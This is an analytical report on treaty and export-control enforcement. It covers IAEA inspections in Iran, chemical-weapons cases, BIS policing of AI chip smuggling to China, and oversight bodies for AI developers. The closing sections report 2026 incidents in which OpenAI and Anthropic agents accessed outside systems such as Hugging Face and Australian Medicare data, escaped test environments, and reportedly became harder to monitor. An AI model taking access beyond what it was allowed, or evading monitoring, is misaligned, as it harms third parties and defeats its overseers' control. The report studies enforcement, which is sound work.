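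Najafi argues that Iran has not suspended its obligations but cannot carry them out, because no country can open bombed sites to inspectors during a war, and that treaty law allows for events that make compliance impossible. The Western powers reply that the agency itself sees no technical or safety reason to stay away. Iran's argument is more persuasive for damaged tunnels than for its refusal to report where its uranium is. Iran could report the location without a visit, although doing so could also help its enemies target the uranium.

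Little had changed when the Board met on 18 November 2026. Grossi reported that Iran had supplied no information on its nuclear material and facilities apart from the Bushehr power plant, and that the agency had lost track of the enriched uranium about 18 months earlier, according to Asharq Al-Awsat (2026). Inspectors had visited Bushehr in September, and Grossi proposed gradual technical steps towards their return to other sites. Three days before the meeting, Iran's deputy foreign minister had ruled out access to the damaged sites until the war ended permanently and Iran's conditions were met. The fighting had not stopped, and American aircraft hit an Iranian missile site the day before the meeting, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026).

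The strikes badly damaged Iran's enrichment plants, and Grossi said in October that he had seen no sign of attempts to rebuild them. But before the attacks Iran held 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. The agency believes over 200 kilograms remain at one site. That could leave as much as 240 kilograms, or about five weapons' worth, somewhere else or under rubble. The strikes reduced what Iran could do with its uranium but made it much harder to know where the uranium is.

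In September, a bill to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty was awaiting approval from the speaker of Iran's parliament, Mehr News Agency reported in *NPT withdrawal bill submitted to parliament presiding board*. In November, a senior member of parliament still called withdrawal a national demand, according to Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026). The threat may be partly a bargaining tool, but leaving would end the legal basis for most inspections.

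### Disputes settled by consultation

These four cases are famous because they went badly. Revill and colleagues compared the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and found that outright violations are rare and that governments settle many lesser disputes in private. In the early years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, members often missed obligations because the text was unclear or they had underestimated the work. They resolved most of these problems among themselves or with the OPCW's help, without calling them non-compliance. Such cases fit the management position that most breaches are not calculated.

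The arms control treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, had no inspectorate to rule on disputes. Each side collected its own evidence and raised concerns in a joint commission. *Monitoring, Verification, and Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019) describes one dispute settled this way, over a new Russian missile with several warheads. The dispute over the radar at Krasnoyarsk took longer to settle. The United States raised it in 1983, and the Soviet Union at first claimed that the radar was for tracking objects in space. The Soviet government did not admit the violation and agree to dismantle the radar until 1989.

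Podvig and Woolf conclude that political commitment to arms control decides whether such talks succeed. The consultation procedures were much the same in the disputes over the radar and over a new cruise missile that Russia deployed in the 2010s, but only the radar dispute was settled. The radar had little military value, and by 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev wanted deeper agreements with Washington. In the later dispute, the United States declared that the missile violated the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, Russia denied it, and the treaty collapsed in 2019. Relations had soured by then, and each side kept important information secret.

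Consultation can also calm a dispute without establishing what happened. In 1997 Cuba accused the United States of attacking its crops with insects, and members of the Biological Weapons Convention held a formal meeting about it. They reached no clear conclusion, but Revill and colleagues report that both governments were satisfied with how the other members had handled the dispute. Without inspectors, the members could not have done much more. If Cuba had been right, though, the process would have done little to deter another attack.

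Quiet talks therefore work best when the accused state made a mistake, or when it broke a rule for a small advantage and now values the treaty more. In other cases, they carry a risk. Revill and colleagues warn that delaying a difficult dispute may encourage non-compliance, and that special inspections may become unusable if nobody requests them. The IAEA has requested only two. Romania invited the first in 1992, and North Korea refused the second.

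### Does an unpunished violation spread?

The cases offer more evidence that unpunished violators reoffend than that other states copy them. Iraq began using chemical weapons against Iran in 1983. UN investigators confirmed the attacks, and the Security Council condemned them but imposed no penalty. Iraq used the weapons more heavily as the war went on, and in 1988 it killed thousands of Kurdish civilians with them at Halabja. Syria also kept using chemical weapons after the Council failed to punish it. Both governments had strong military reasons to continue, so impunity was probably not the only cause.

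Evidence that other states learn from such cases is anecdotal. Assassins used nerve agents in Malaysia in 2017 and in England in 2018, after chemical attacks in Syria had gone unpunished for several years. The OPCW has since found riot-control gas in samples from the front in Ukraine. The North Korean and Russian governments, which others hold responsible, had their own motives and old chemical programmes. Researchers would need records of what their officials were thinking to show that Syria influenced them.

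Some violations led governments to strengthen arms control. They completed the Chemical Weapons Convention, with its inspectorate, four years after the chemical attack on Halabja, and the discovery of Iraq's secret enrichment programme led to the IAEA's Additional Protocol. Revill and colleagues call serious violations deeply corrosive to a treaty, but they offer no measurements to support this.

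No state has left the Non-Proliferation Treaty since North Korea did in 2003. This is reassuring, but one withdrawal is too little data to rule out the possibility that a withdrawal encourages others. Even if states now left at an average rate of one every eight years, there would be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing none for 24 years. A slower rate, such as one every 20 years, would be easily consistent with the record.

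Quantitative research on nuclear proliferation has mostly examined whether treaties and sanctions deter states in the first place, rather than what happens after inspectors find violations. Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016), in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, found that members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, after adjusting for the kinds of states that join. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argued that sanctions look ineffective because they are mostly imposed on governments that never feared them. Since the United States made the threat of sanctions credible in the 1970s, states that depend on it for trade or aid have tended not to start nuclear weapons programmes.

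Miller's argument implies that weak responses in the four cases could leave some other states deterred. Iraq, Syria, North Korea and Iran are among the states least sensitive to Western pressure. A close American ally, for example, could still be deterred because it would have more to fear from the United States than from the Security Council. The vetoes are most likely to weaken deterrence among states with a protector of their own.

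### Weak inspectors and divided backers

One way to tell a weak inspectorate from divided backers is to check whether a violation had been found before the response failed. Investigators had already named the Syrian government, the panel on North Korea had named sanctions-breakers year after year, and the Board had declared Iran non-compliant, so more inspectors would not have changed the votes. By contrast, Cuba's complaint produced no finding because there was no inspectorate, and the gap in knowledge about Iraq between 1998 and 2002 arose because inspectors lacked access.

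Suppose that the Security Council punishes a violator only if all five permanent members let a resolution pass, and that each independently does so 90 per cent of the time. The response probability r is then 0.59. If one member protects the violator and lets a resolution pass only 5 per cent of the time, r falls to 0.03. With r that low, better detection adds almost nothing to the chance of punishment.

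Division among governments can also weaken the monitoring bodies themselves. Russia's vetoes ended the Syrian investigation and the North Korea panel, and the large contributors that pay the IAEA late leave it short of cash. A government that wants to shield an ally can undermine either the detection of violations or the response to them, and one vote is enough to close a small body.

States that back enforcement have found three ways around a Security Council veto. The OPCW's members decided by majority, the Iran deal made the return of sanctions automatic, and eleven states set up their own replacement for the North Korea panel. Each preserved a finding or penalty that the Council would have blocked. None made the dissenting powers cooperate, and those powers were often the violator's main trading partners or arms suppliers.

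Military strikes avoid the veto too, so violators can be punished even when the Council is divided. The strikes on Iran were a far harsher punishment than any sanctions committee would have imposed. But the states that used force had not agreed with the other backers on what Iran could do to make them stop, and a punishment deters much less if its target sees no way to avoid it. Governments now deciding whether to admit inspectors also know that Iraq did so in 2002 and was invaded four months later.

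## Enforcement of export controls on AI chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, enforces American export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses, including the chips used to train and run AI systems. The United States restricts sales of the most advanced chips to China. BIS both looks for violations and punishes them, including with fines, so it does not have to persuade the UN Security Council to act, and no foreign government can veto its penalties. It still depends on Congress for money, on other governments for access to warehouses abroad, and on a White House that has changed the rules several times since 2025.

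### What BIS does

Exporters must get a licence from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) before they ship controlled goods to certain countries or buyers. BIS also keeps the Entity List of foreign organisations it considers a security risk, and exporters need special permission to supply them. After a sale, BIS officers carry out end-use checks, visiting the buyer to see whether the goods are where the exporter said they would be. BIS agents in the United States investigate suspected violations. BIS can fine a company or bar it from exporting, and federal prosecutors bring criminal cases.

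The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed over 1,440 end-use checks in 60 countries in fiscal 2024, according to its *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request*. It processed more than 45,000 licence applications in 2024, according to an amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026), which makes roughly one check for every 31 applications. Coverage of AI chips may be thinner, because many chips that ended up in China first went to countries where the exporter needed no licence and so filed no application.

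### Why chips are hard to follow

American controls apply to a chip however often it changes hands, but BIS mostly sees what the first seller and buyer declare. The case of Greg Lui, a Californian computer dealer whom federal agents arrested in October 2026, shows how a buyer can exploit this. Prosecutors say he bought servers containing Nvidia chips, gave the manufacturers false papers naming customers in Malaysia and Singapore, and used freight companies there to send the servers on to China. The packing list for one order of 27 servers, costing about $7.6 million, gave Kuala Lumpur as the destination. Soon afterwards, an alleged accomplice emailed a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone to China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026).

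An on-site inspection can miss a diversion. In a separate case, prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of American AI technology. One of them, a contractor named Ting-Wei Sun, helped set up dummy servers in December 2025 and lied to a Commerce Department officer who had come to inspect equipment that was already in China, according to the indictment reported in The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Sun has pleaded guilty. The company is not a defendant. Nuclear inspectors guard against the same trick by measuring canisters instead of counting them. An officer who counts server cases without switching them on has a low b.

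Chinese companies can also use restricted chips without importing them, by renting computing power from data centres in other countries.

### The shortage in BIS's own figures

BIS's 2026 budget request puts the average load at 26 cases and 19 leads per enforcement agent. A later page gives 23 cases per field agent, compared with a typical 6 to 10 for agents doing similar work at the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations. At 23 cases each, the roughly 150 criminal investigators BIS had at the time would have had about 3,500 open cases. According to the request, the load prevents agents from addressing many potential violations.

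Its published figures mix posts that exist with posts it hoped for, so the table separates them. Money is in millions of dollars.

| Fiscal year | Status | Whole bureau | Enforcement | Enforcement posts | Officers abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Funded | 191 | 86 | 247 | 12 (in post in 2025) |
| 2026 | Requested | 303 | 192 | 473 | 30 |
| 2026 | Funded | 235 | 122 | 299 | 25 |
| 2027 | Requested | 450 | 301 | 669 | 65 |

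The funded enforcement figures for 2026 and the request for 2027 come from the testimony of BIS's head, Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*. His count of 25 officials "stationed overseas" may include posts that BIS had not yet filled. The House amendment lists 11 officers abroad in 2025, one fewer than BIS does. Torres Trade Law's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (2026) gives the 2027 enforcement request as $255 million, not $301 million.

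A House committee's bill provided the full $303 million requested for 2026, according to Export Compliance Daily's *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* (2025), while the Senate committee approved $211 million. The law President Trump signed in January 2026 provided $235 million, the House Appropriations Committee reported. Enforcement therefore received about a third of the additional money BIS had asked for and 52 of the 226 additional posts. Even if every new post went to an agent, the average agent's load would fall only from 23 cases to about 17.

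In March 2025 the White House budget office moved to block about $20 million of BIS's money, more than a tenth of its budget, according to Axios' *Tech group pushes back on Trump BIS budget cuts* (2025). But within two months the administration requested the largest increase in the bureau's history.

BIS has too few staff for its workload, even though it has grown. Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that BIS's funding roughly doubled between fiscal 2013 and 2024 and that its funded posts rose from 403 to 585. Over the same period, BIS took on controls covering much more of the semiconductor industry, and new wars and sanctions added to its work.

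Officials also argue that new agents would pay for themselves. The enforcement branch's chief, Peters (2026), reports in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* that the branch had $87 million in fiscal 2025 and brought in about $278 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution. But this income is uneven. In fiscal 2024, civil penalties and criminal fines totaled less than $12 million. Income is also a poor target for a body meant to deter, because there would be no fines if everyone obeyed the rules.

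### How many chips reach China

Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because they relied largely on press reports and other fragmentary evidence, and had to assume how much smuggling goes unreported.

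Two court cases provide a rough check on Grunewald and Fist's range. Lui's alleged sales came to more than $300 million, which brings the total for the Lui and Super Micro schemes to about $2.8 billion. At the price Lui paid for the 27 servers, that would buy around 10,000 servers, or 80,000 chips if each server holds eight. The real number is probably lower because the Super Micro case includes newer, more expensive chips. The schemes also ran over several years, and some of the allegations are unproven. Super Micro's co-founder, the most senior defendant, has pleaded not guilty. Still, two cases of this size make the bottom of the range look unlikely.

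More prosecutions do not necessarily mean more smuggling, since prosecutions also rise when investigators work harder. Peters told Congress in February 2026 that violators "exploit our limited numbers by increasing their diversion activities" and by using more complex networks. This closely matches enforcement swamping, and Peters is the official best placed to know. But he was also asking for a bigger budget, and he offered no figures showing that violators had noticed the shortage of agents. They may have been responding to demand for chips, which grew enormously in the same years.

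Chip prices in China give some indication of how risky smugglers think their business is. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that racks of eight Nvidia B200 chips were selling there for about 50% more than in the United States. If a smuggler buys at the US price, sells at the Chinese price and loses the whole rack when caught, he breaks even when one shipment in three fails. Since the trade continued, smugglers presumably expected to lose less than a third of their shipments, and fewer still given transport costs and the risk of prison. The controls raised prices for Chinese buyers, but not by enough to put them off. More than a year later, Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* described demand in China as still sky-high.

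### Large fines and small traders

In February 2026 Applied Materials, an American maker of chip-making equipment, agreed to pay about $252 million for unlicensed shipments to a Chinese company on the Entity List. This was the legal maximum and the second-largest penalty BIS had ever imposed. The design software company Cadence had earlier agreed to pay a combined $140 million to BIS and the Justice Department. In June 2026 BIS fined the German engineering company Bosch about $36 million over sales to Huawei. None of the three cases concerned smuggled AI chips, but chip suppliers and server makers face the same law.

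BIS can fine a company up to twice the value of an illegal transaction, or about $374,000 if that is more. If a company makes a 20 per cent profit on a sale, the maximum fine is ten times the profit, so it deters as long as the company expects to be punished at least one time in ten. An established American manufacturer could reasonably put the risk higher than that, because it keeps records, employs people who might report it and cannot easily disappear.

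The calculation is different for a trader who sets up a company to move one consignment. Suppose the deal earns $500,000 and the company has another $50,000 in the bank. BIS can take both, but the threshold is then 0.5/0.55, or 91 per cent. Peters asked Congress for higher maximum fines, and compared the present limit with the $1.2 million per transaction that applies to arms exports. Raising the limit to that level would do little to deter this trader, who could not pay the current maximum either. It would also make no difference to orders worth more than $600,000, for which the current maximum of twice the order's value already exceeds $1.2 million.

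Prison is the penalty that a small trader has reason to fear. Lui faces a statutory maximum of 50 years, according to CBS News' *LA County man accused of smuggling $300 million of computer servers*. That is a strong deterrent for someone in California, but a much weaker one for a partner in a country that will not arrest him. Other governments can fill some of the gap. In September 2026, for example, prosecutors in Taiwan indicted nine people over exports of Nvidia's B300 chips. But enforcement is also slow. The shipments in the Lui case took place mainly in 2023 and 2024, and his company received more than $176 million from two Malaysian firms in 2024 alone. On the prosecutors' account, smuggling paid very well for at least two years, although Nvidia called it "a losing proposition" after Lui's arrest, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*.

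The facts roughly fit the view that large, rare penalties influence established companies while small intermediaries face too little risk to care, but the evidence that big companies are deterred is thin. Bosch added 66 compliance staff, according to Ford, a trade consultant, but it did so after discovering its own violations, which it reported to the authorities. Its experience shows that a company improves once it is in trouble, but is not evidence that other companies change when they read about the fine. Law firms and consultants now urge their clients to spend more on compliance, but they have a commercial interest in doing so. A survey of what exporters spent on compliance before and after February 2026 would be better evidence.

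Some of these violations also look more like what the management school of treaty scholars would expect. BIS found that Bosch's small export control team had lacked the expertise to handle a new rule. Applied Materials' staff used a test from customs law that does not appear in the export regulations. A bigger fine does not correct a misreading of the rules, though it may persuade a company to hire a specialist. However, the mistake suited Applied Materials because, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), the company had moved assembly work to South Korea to avoid losing a listed customer's business.

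The Super Micro case further blurs the line between the two groups, because prosecutors have charged a co-founder and a sales manager of a large American company. A fine on the company may do little to deter an employee who earns commission now and expects to leave before any investigation ends. Because companies sometimes report themselves and smugglers never do, the list of penalties reflects how easily violations are found rather than how common they are.

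This evidence suggests that BIS would gain more from raising the chance of punishment than from raising fines, and research on the certainty and severity of punishment tends to support that. BIS would need agents to do so. In fiscal 2024 it brought nearly 70 administrative actions, including 42 orders barring people whom courts had already convicted. That is very few compared with some 3,500 open cases, though many cases presumably involve no violation or end in a criminal trial or a warning.

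### Changing rules and departing staff

Since January 2025, the rules have changed faster than most investigations finish. In its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it, but by mid-2026 had not formally repealed or replaced it. In September 2025, BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended its controls to companies at least half owned by firms on the Entity List. Less than two months later, it suspended the rule until November 2026 as part of trade negotiations with China.

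In January 2026 BIS also stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to sell certain advanced chips to China, and began to judge each application separately. Kessler confirmed in July that Nvidia's H200 chips had begun shipping to China, according to Legis1. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia had stopped selling them there by early December.

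These reversals could weaken deterrence or strengthen it. The H200 is one of the chips named in the Super Micro indictment, but companies could already apply to sell it to China legally when prosecutors filed the charges in March 2026. Traders who saw this may doubt that juries and officials will treat the next offence as serious. Manufacturers may put off paying for compliance systems that a trade deal could make unnecessary. But legal H200 sales also reduce what smugglers can charge for the chip, which lowers g. This benefit disappears when the legal sales stop, and it never applied to the newer chips that remained off limits.

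Critics say the bureau is also failing at its routine work. In a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), its senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, wrote that the average licence took 62 days in 2025, up from 38 in 2023. She added that BIS had processed a fifth fewer applications than its average for 2019 to 2023, and had added nobody to the Entity List since October 2025, after adding 465 entries in 2023. Warren blamed the delays partly on the loss of about 20 per cent of staff, but that figure covers the whole Commerce Department, and she had to ask how many people had left BIS. Miller & Chevalier, a law firm that represents exporters, also mentions significant staff turnover at the bureau and a long government shutdown. In *Trump's AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026), published by her office, Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove, another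 Democrat, says she thinks much of the dysfunction comes from the leadership's distrust of career staff. If she is right, a bigger budget would leave much of the problem unsolved.

Slow licensing weakens deterrence by making it more expensive to obey the rules. An exporter that waits two months for a licence may lose the customer to a rival that ships without one, which adds that sale to the gain from breaking the rules.

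Kessler argues that critics use the wrong measures of BIS's performance. In his July testimony, he said that BIS had rubber-stamped licences under the previous administration and that many businesses had treated penalties as a cost of doing business. He pointed out that penalties had risen from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. The Compliance Podcast Network's *Red Flags Rising* (2026) interpreted him as saying that BIS should be judged mainly by whether it increases enforcement, rather than by whether it adds rules or listings.

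His figures are fair evidence against the charge that the agency has stopped working. But large cases take years to build, and the rule that Bosch broke dates from 2020, so part of the recent total probably reflects investigations that began under the administration he criticises. An outdated Entity List also limits enforcement, because agents cannot penalise a sale that the rules allow. This matters less for the most advanced chips than Warren's letter implies, since exporters need a licence to supply them to any company headquartered in China, whether or not it is listed. The list matters more for other technology and for front companies based elsewhere.

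### Tracking built into the chip

If agents can't follow chips through three countries, it might be possible to check the chips' location remotely. The simplest method relies on the speed of light. A trusted computer in Singapore sends a random number to a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia, and the chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and returns it. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away and cannot be in China. A smuggler can only delay the reply, which would make the chip seem farther away. The check fails if someone extracts the key, because a device in Malaysia could then answer for a chip in Shanghai.

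The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, told Congress in March 2026 that tracking requirements for chips were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the Chip Security Act, later said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They never put this in writing. Then, days before its chief executive testified to Congress, Nvidia announced that it would require certain cloud companies outside the United States to use its own tracking technology, as The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports. The threat of legislation may have changed Nvidia's behaviour more than the fines on other firms did.

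The Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to verify where advanced chips are and to tell the government if they suspect that someone has diverted them. In early December congressional leaders agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century, though it had not yet become law. Rehman (2026), a blogger without legal training, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version a House committee passed in March lets the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including periodic on-site audits. That version therefore need not lead to electronic tracking, and it gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman argues that the audits should be random or at very short notice, like nuclear inspections. The dummy servers in the Super Micro case suggest that surprise would matter for chip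 audits too.

Electronic tracking could let regulators check what chip buyers report, as employers' wage reports let Danish tax authorities check what taxpayers report. The comparison is weaker if the chipmaker runs the system, because a company that profits from every sale may be slow to report a good customer. BIS or an independent body would need to see the raw tracking signals.

Tracking would also create work. If exporters had shipped 100,000 tracked servers and 1 per cent stopped reporting each month, mostly because of faults, repairs or network failures, BIS would receive 1,000 alerts a month on top of its existing caseload of roughly 3,500. A few of those servers might be on their way to China, and to find them BIS would need staff to call owners, visit warehouses and question freight companies. If it had too few staff, smugglers would learn that they could switch a server off without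 consequences. Most chips sold before the requirement would remain untracked unless a software update could add tracking.

A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. A server in Kuala Lumpur can answer every signal correctly while a Chinese company rents it over the internet to train a model. In November 2026 the Commerce Department said it would restrict shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where Chinese companies have rented chips this way. Another bill before Congress would let the department regulate remote access to chips. To enforce such a rule, investigators would have to establish who is behind each rental contract, and the customer could be a newly formed company in a third country.

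## Oversight of AI developers and their systems

Export controls on chips have to reach thousands of buyers and middlemen, but only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, so a small monitoring body could in principle know each of them well. Two of these companies are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. In 2026 both disclosed that their AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own, using tools such as a web browser) had gained access to other organisations' computers during testing or training. No oversight body was the first to notice any of the best-documented cases.

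### Who watches the developers

Three public bodies do most of the work of overseeing AI developers and their systems. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU's AI Act. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body in the British government's technology department, tests models for dangerous abilities. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, does similar testing. Private auditors should eventually join them, under a law in Illinois and a voluntary accord that six American companies signed at the White House.

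| | Staff | Budget | Right of access | Power to punish | Who must act on a finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | About 145, including 38 in AI safety | Part of the European Commission's | Legal right to documents and models | Fines; restriction or recall of a model | The Commission itself |
| UK AISI | Over 100 technical staff (2025) | About £66 million a year (2025) | By agreement | None | The developer or ministers |
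| US CAISI | Probably a few dozen | About $10 million (2024) | By agreement | None | The developer or other federal agencies |
| Illinois auditors, from 2028 | Private firms | Probably fees from developers | Under state law | None | State authorities |
| Accord auditors | Private firms | Probably fees from developers | By voluntary promise | None | The company's board |

Most of the AI Office's staff do not supervise the leading developers. A Commission official told Soares (2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*) that the office had 145 staff, with 34 in the regulation and compliance team and 38 in the AI safety team. Other counts differ slightly. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told a member of the European Parliament that over 40 people worked in the safety unit (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s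 AI Office*), while Stan (2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*) gives 36.

The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, but they depend on the EU's 2027 budget. A researcher cited in Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* estimated that about 35 people oversee the most powerful models and that the job probably needs more than 150. If every new post went to that work, the AI Office would have about half the staff he thinks it needs for it. Recruitment is slow because EU pay scales cannot match what AI companies offer.

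The British and American institutes rely on developers to give them access to their systems, which has worked better than one might expect. In late 2024 they jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, and in 2025 CAISI found flaws in one of OpenAI's agents, which OpenAI fixed within a business day. CAISI has also tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek without needing permission, because DeepSeek publishes them for anyone to download. But a developer can withdraw from a voluntary arrangement at any time, and it has the most reason to do so when it expects an unfavourable result.

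### European powers and their first use

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks, took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, obtain access to a model for testing and order a developer to reduce a risk, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication. It can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that investigators may interview a company's staff and that the EU can cut off the company's access to the European market. In July, the Commission adopted procedural rules that cover testing a model through an API, the interface that customers' software uses, according to the law firm Sorainen (2026).

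A developer with a turnover of €20 billion faces a maximum fine of €600 million. Suppose it could earn an extra €150 million by skipping a precaution and releasing a model early. If it expected to forfeit that gain and pay the full fine when caught, a 20 per cent chance of punishment would deter it. If it expected a fine of only a tenth of the maximum, the chance would have to be 71 per cent. Deterrence therefore depends heavily on how the Commission uses its powers in the first few cases, because developers have no precedents from which to estimate the likely fine.

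The European Commission plans to start with technical discussions with developers rather than fines. In its guidance, it calls these discussions a "first tool of choice" and reserves its new powers for cases they cannot resolve. This is close to the management position and is a reasonable way to begin with a law this new. But before August, a group of researchers and civil-society organisations urged the Commission to use its powers with confidence. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

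The first formal step came in late August, when the AI Office demanded information about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One asked developers of the most advanced models how they secure their models, use outside evaluators and monitor the models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not joined the informal discussions. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such companies, says in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent them on 24 August. Virkkunen may have confirmed them on the later date.

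In September a Commission spokesperson said it was high time developers got their most advanced models under control. The Commission was also building secure test environments so it would not have to rely only on what developers told it, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about the summer's incidents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which cites Euronews.

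On 6 November the AI Office questioned both companies again, asking how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe and which models were involved, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). It also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices, and about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). If those reports are right, b in the deterrence condition is falling even for a developer that watches its agents closely. The companies replied on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*.

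The Commission plans to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI in December or January, according to unnamed people quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Four months is a short time for a new enforcer to build a case, so the lack of fines is weak evidence that the Commission is unwilling to impose them.

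### Models that developers never released

The incidents may fall partly outside the AI Act. Its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. Zhang Ying (2026), a Chinese legal commentator, explains that many of the duties apply only to companies that put a model on the market, and thinks the legislators had a finished product in mind and did not foresee that a model could do damage during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raises doubt about whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment.

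People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, though no court has tested this interpretation. The Act also requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise during development, and to notify the Commission when they know they are developing such a model. The notice requirement would make little sense if the Act covered only what happens after release.

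The exemption probably matters more in some incidents than in others. OpenAI said its flagship model, Sol, was one of the two that broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The Commission would have a stronger case over a model that OpenAI was already selling in Europe. The model that entered Australia's Medicare system was for internal use only. If the exemption covers such models, a developer could face stricter rules for a chatbot than for a more capable agent that it never sells.

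Even with a clear legal case, the Commission would have to accept a dispute with the United States. After the EU announced in July that it was fining Google €890 million under a different law, President Trump said the EU would pay "a very big price". No foreign government can veto a fine under the AI Act, but the United States can respond with tariffs. That pressure lowers r even though the AI Office keeps all its powers.

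### Audits in Illinois and at the White House

American states have gone further towards regulating what happens before release. Under California's law, the computing power a developer uses to retrain a model helps determine whether the rules apply, and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act explicitly covers development as well as release. Zhang points out that the main disclosure duties in both states still begin at deployment. In Zhang's view, the states control earlier stages indirectly, through risk assessments of internal use and annual third-party audits.

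The Illinois audits, which begin in 2028, are annual, so they are a slow way to find an intrusion. If incidents happen evenly through the year and the auditor reviews the records at year's end, the average incident will be six months old before anyone outside the company looks. The audits could be more useful for checking whether a developer's own monitoring works and whether the developer reported everything it found. For that, auditors would need the raw records of what agents did, because a written safety policy would look much the same whether or not anyone followed it.

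Auditors' independence matters as much as their access. If developers choose and pay their own auditors, the auditors will have the same conflict of interest as those in Gujarat. Illinois has only a few developers to audit, so it could cheaply copy the central pool and rechecks tried in Gujarat. It might be harder to find auditors who understand the technology but do not depend on the developers for work.

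Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. They promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, according to the Associated Press. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it morally binding and said he would appoint someone to oversee it.

The accord could still help a board that wants to avoid harm but does not know what its engineers are doing. It offers much less protection when the board knows about a risk and accepts it for commercial reasons, because the auditor would be reporting to the people who made that decision. A company that broke its promise would lose some of its reputation if outsiders heard about it, so deterrence depends largely on whether auditors may publish their findings or take them to a regulator.

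### Who noticed the 2026 incidents

An OpenAI agent gained access to non-public Medicare statistics in Australia on 18 June. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, OpenAI learnt of this in August and told the government on 10 September by emailing a publicly listed address. Depending on when in August it found out, OpenAI took six to eleven weeks to notice the access and another ten days to six weeks to report it, 84 days in total. The company said that the agent had not reached personal health records.

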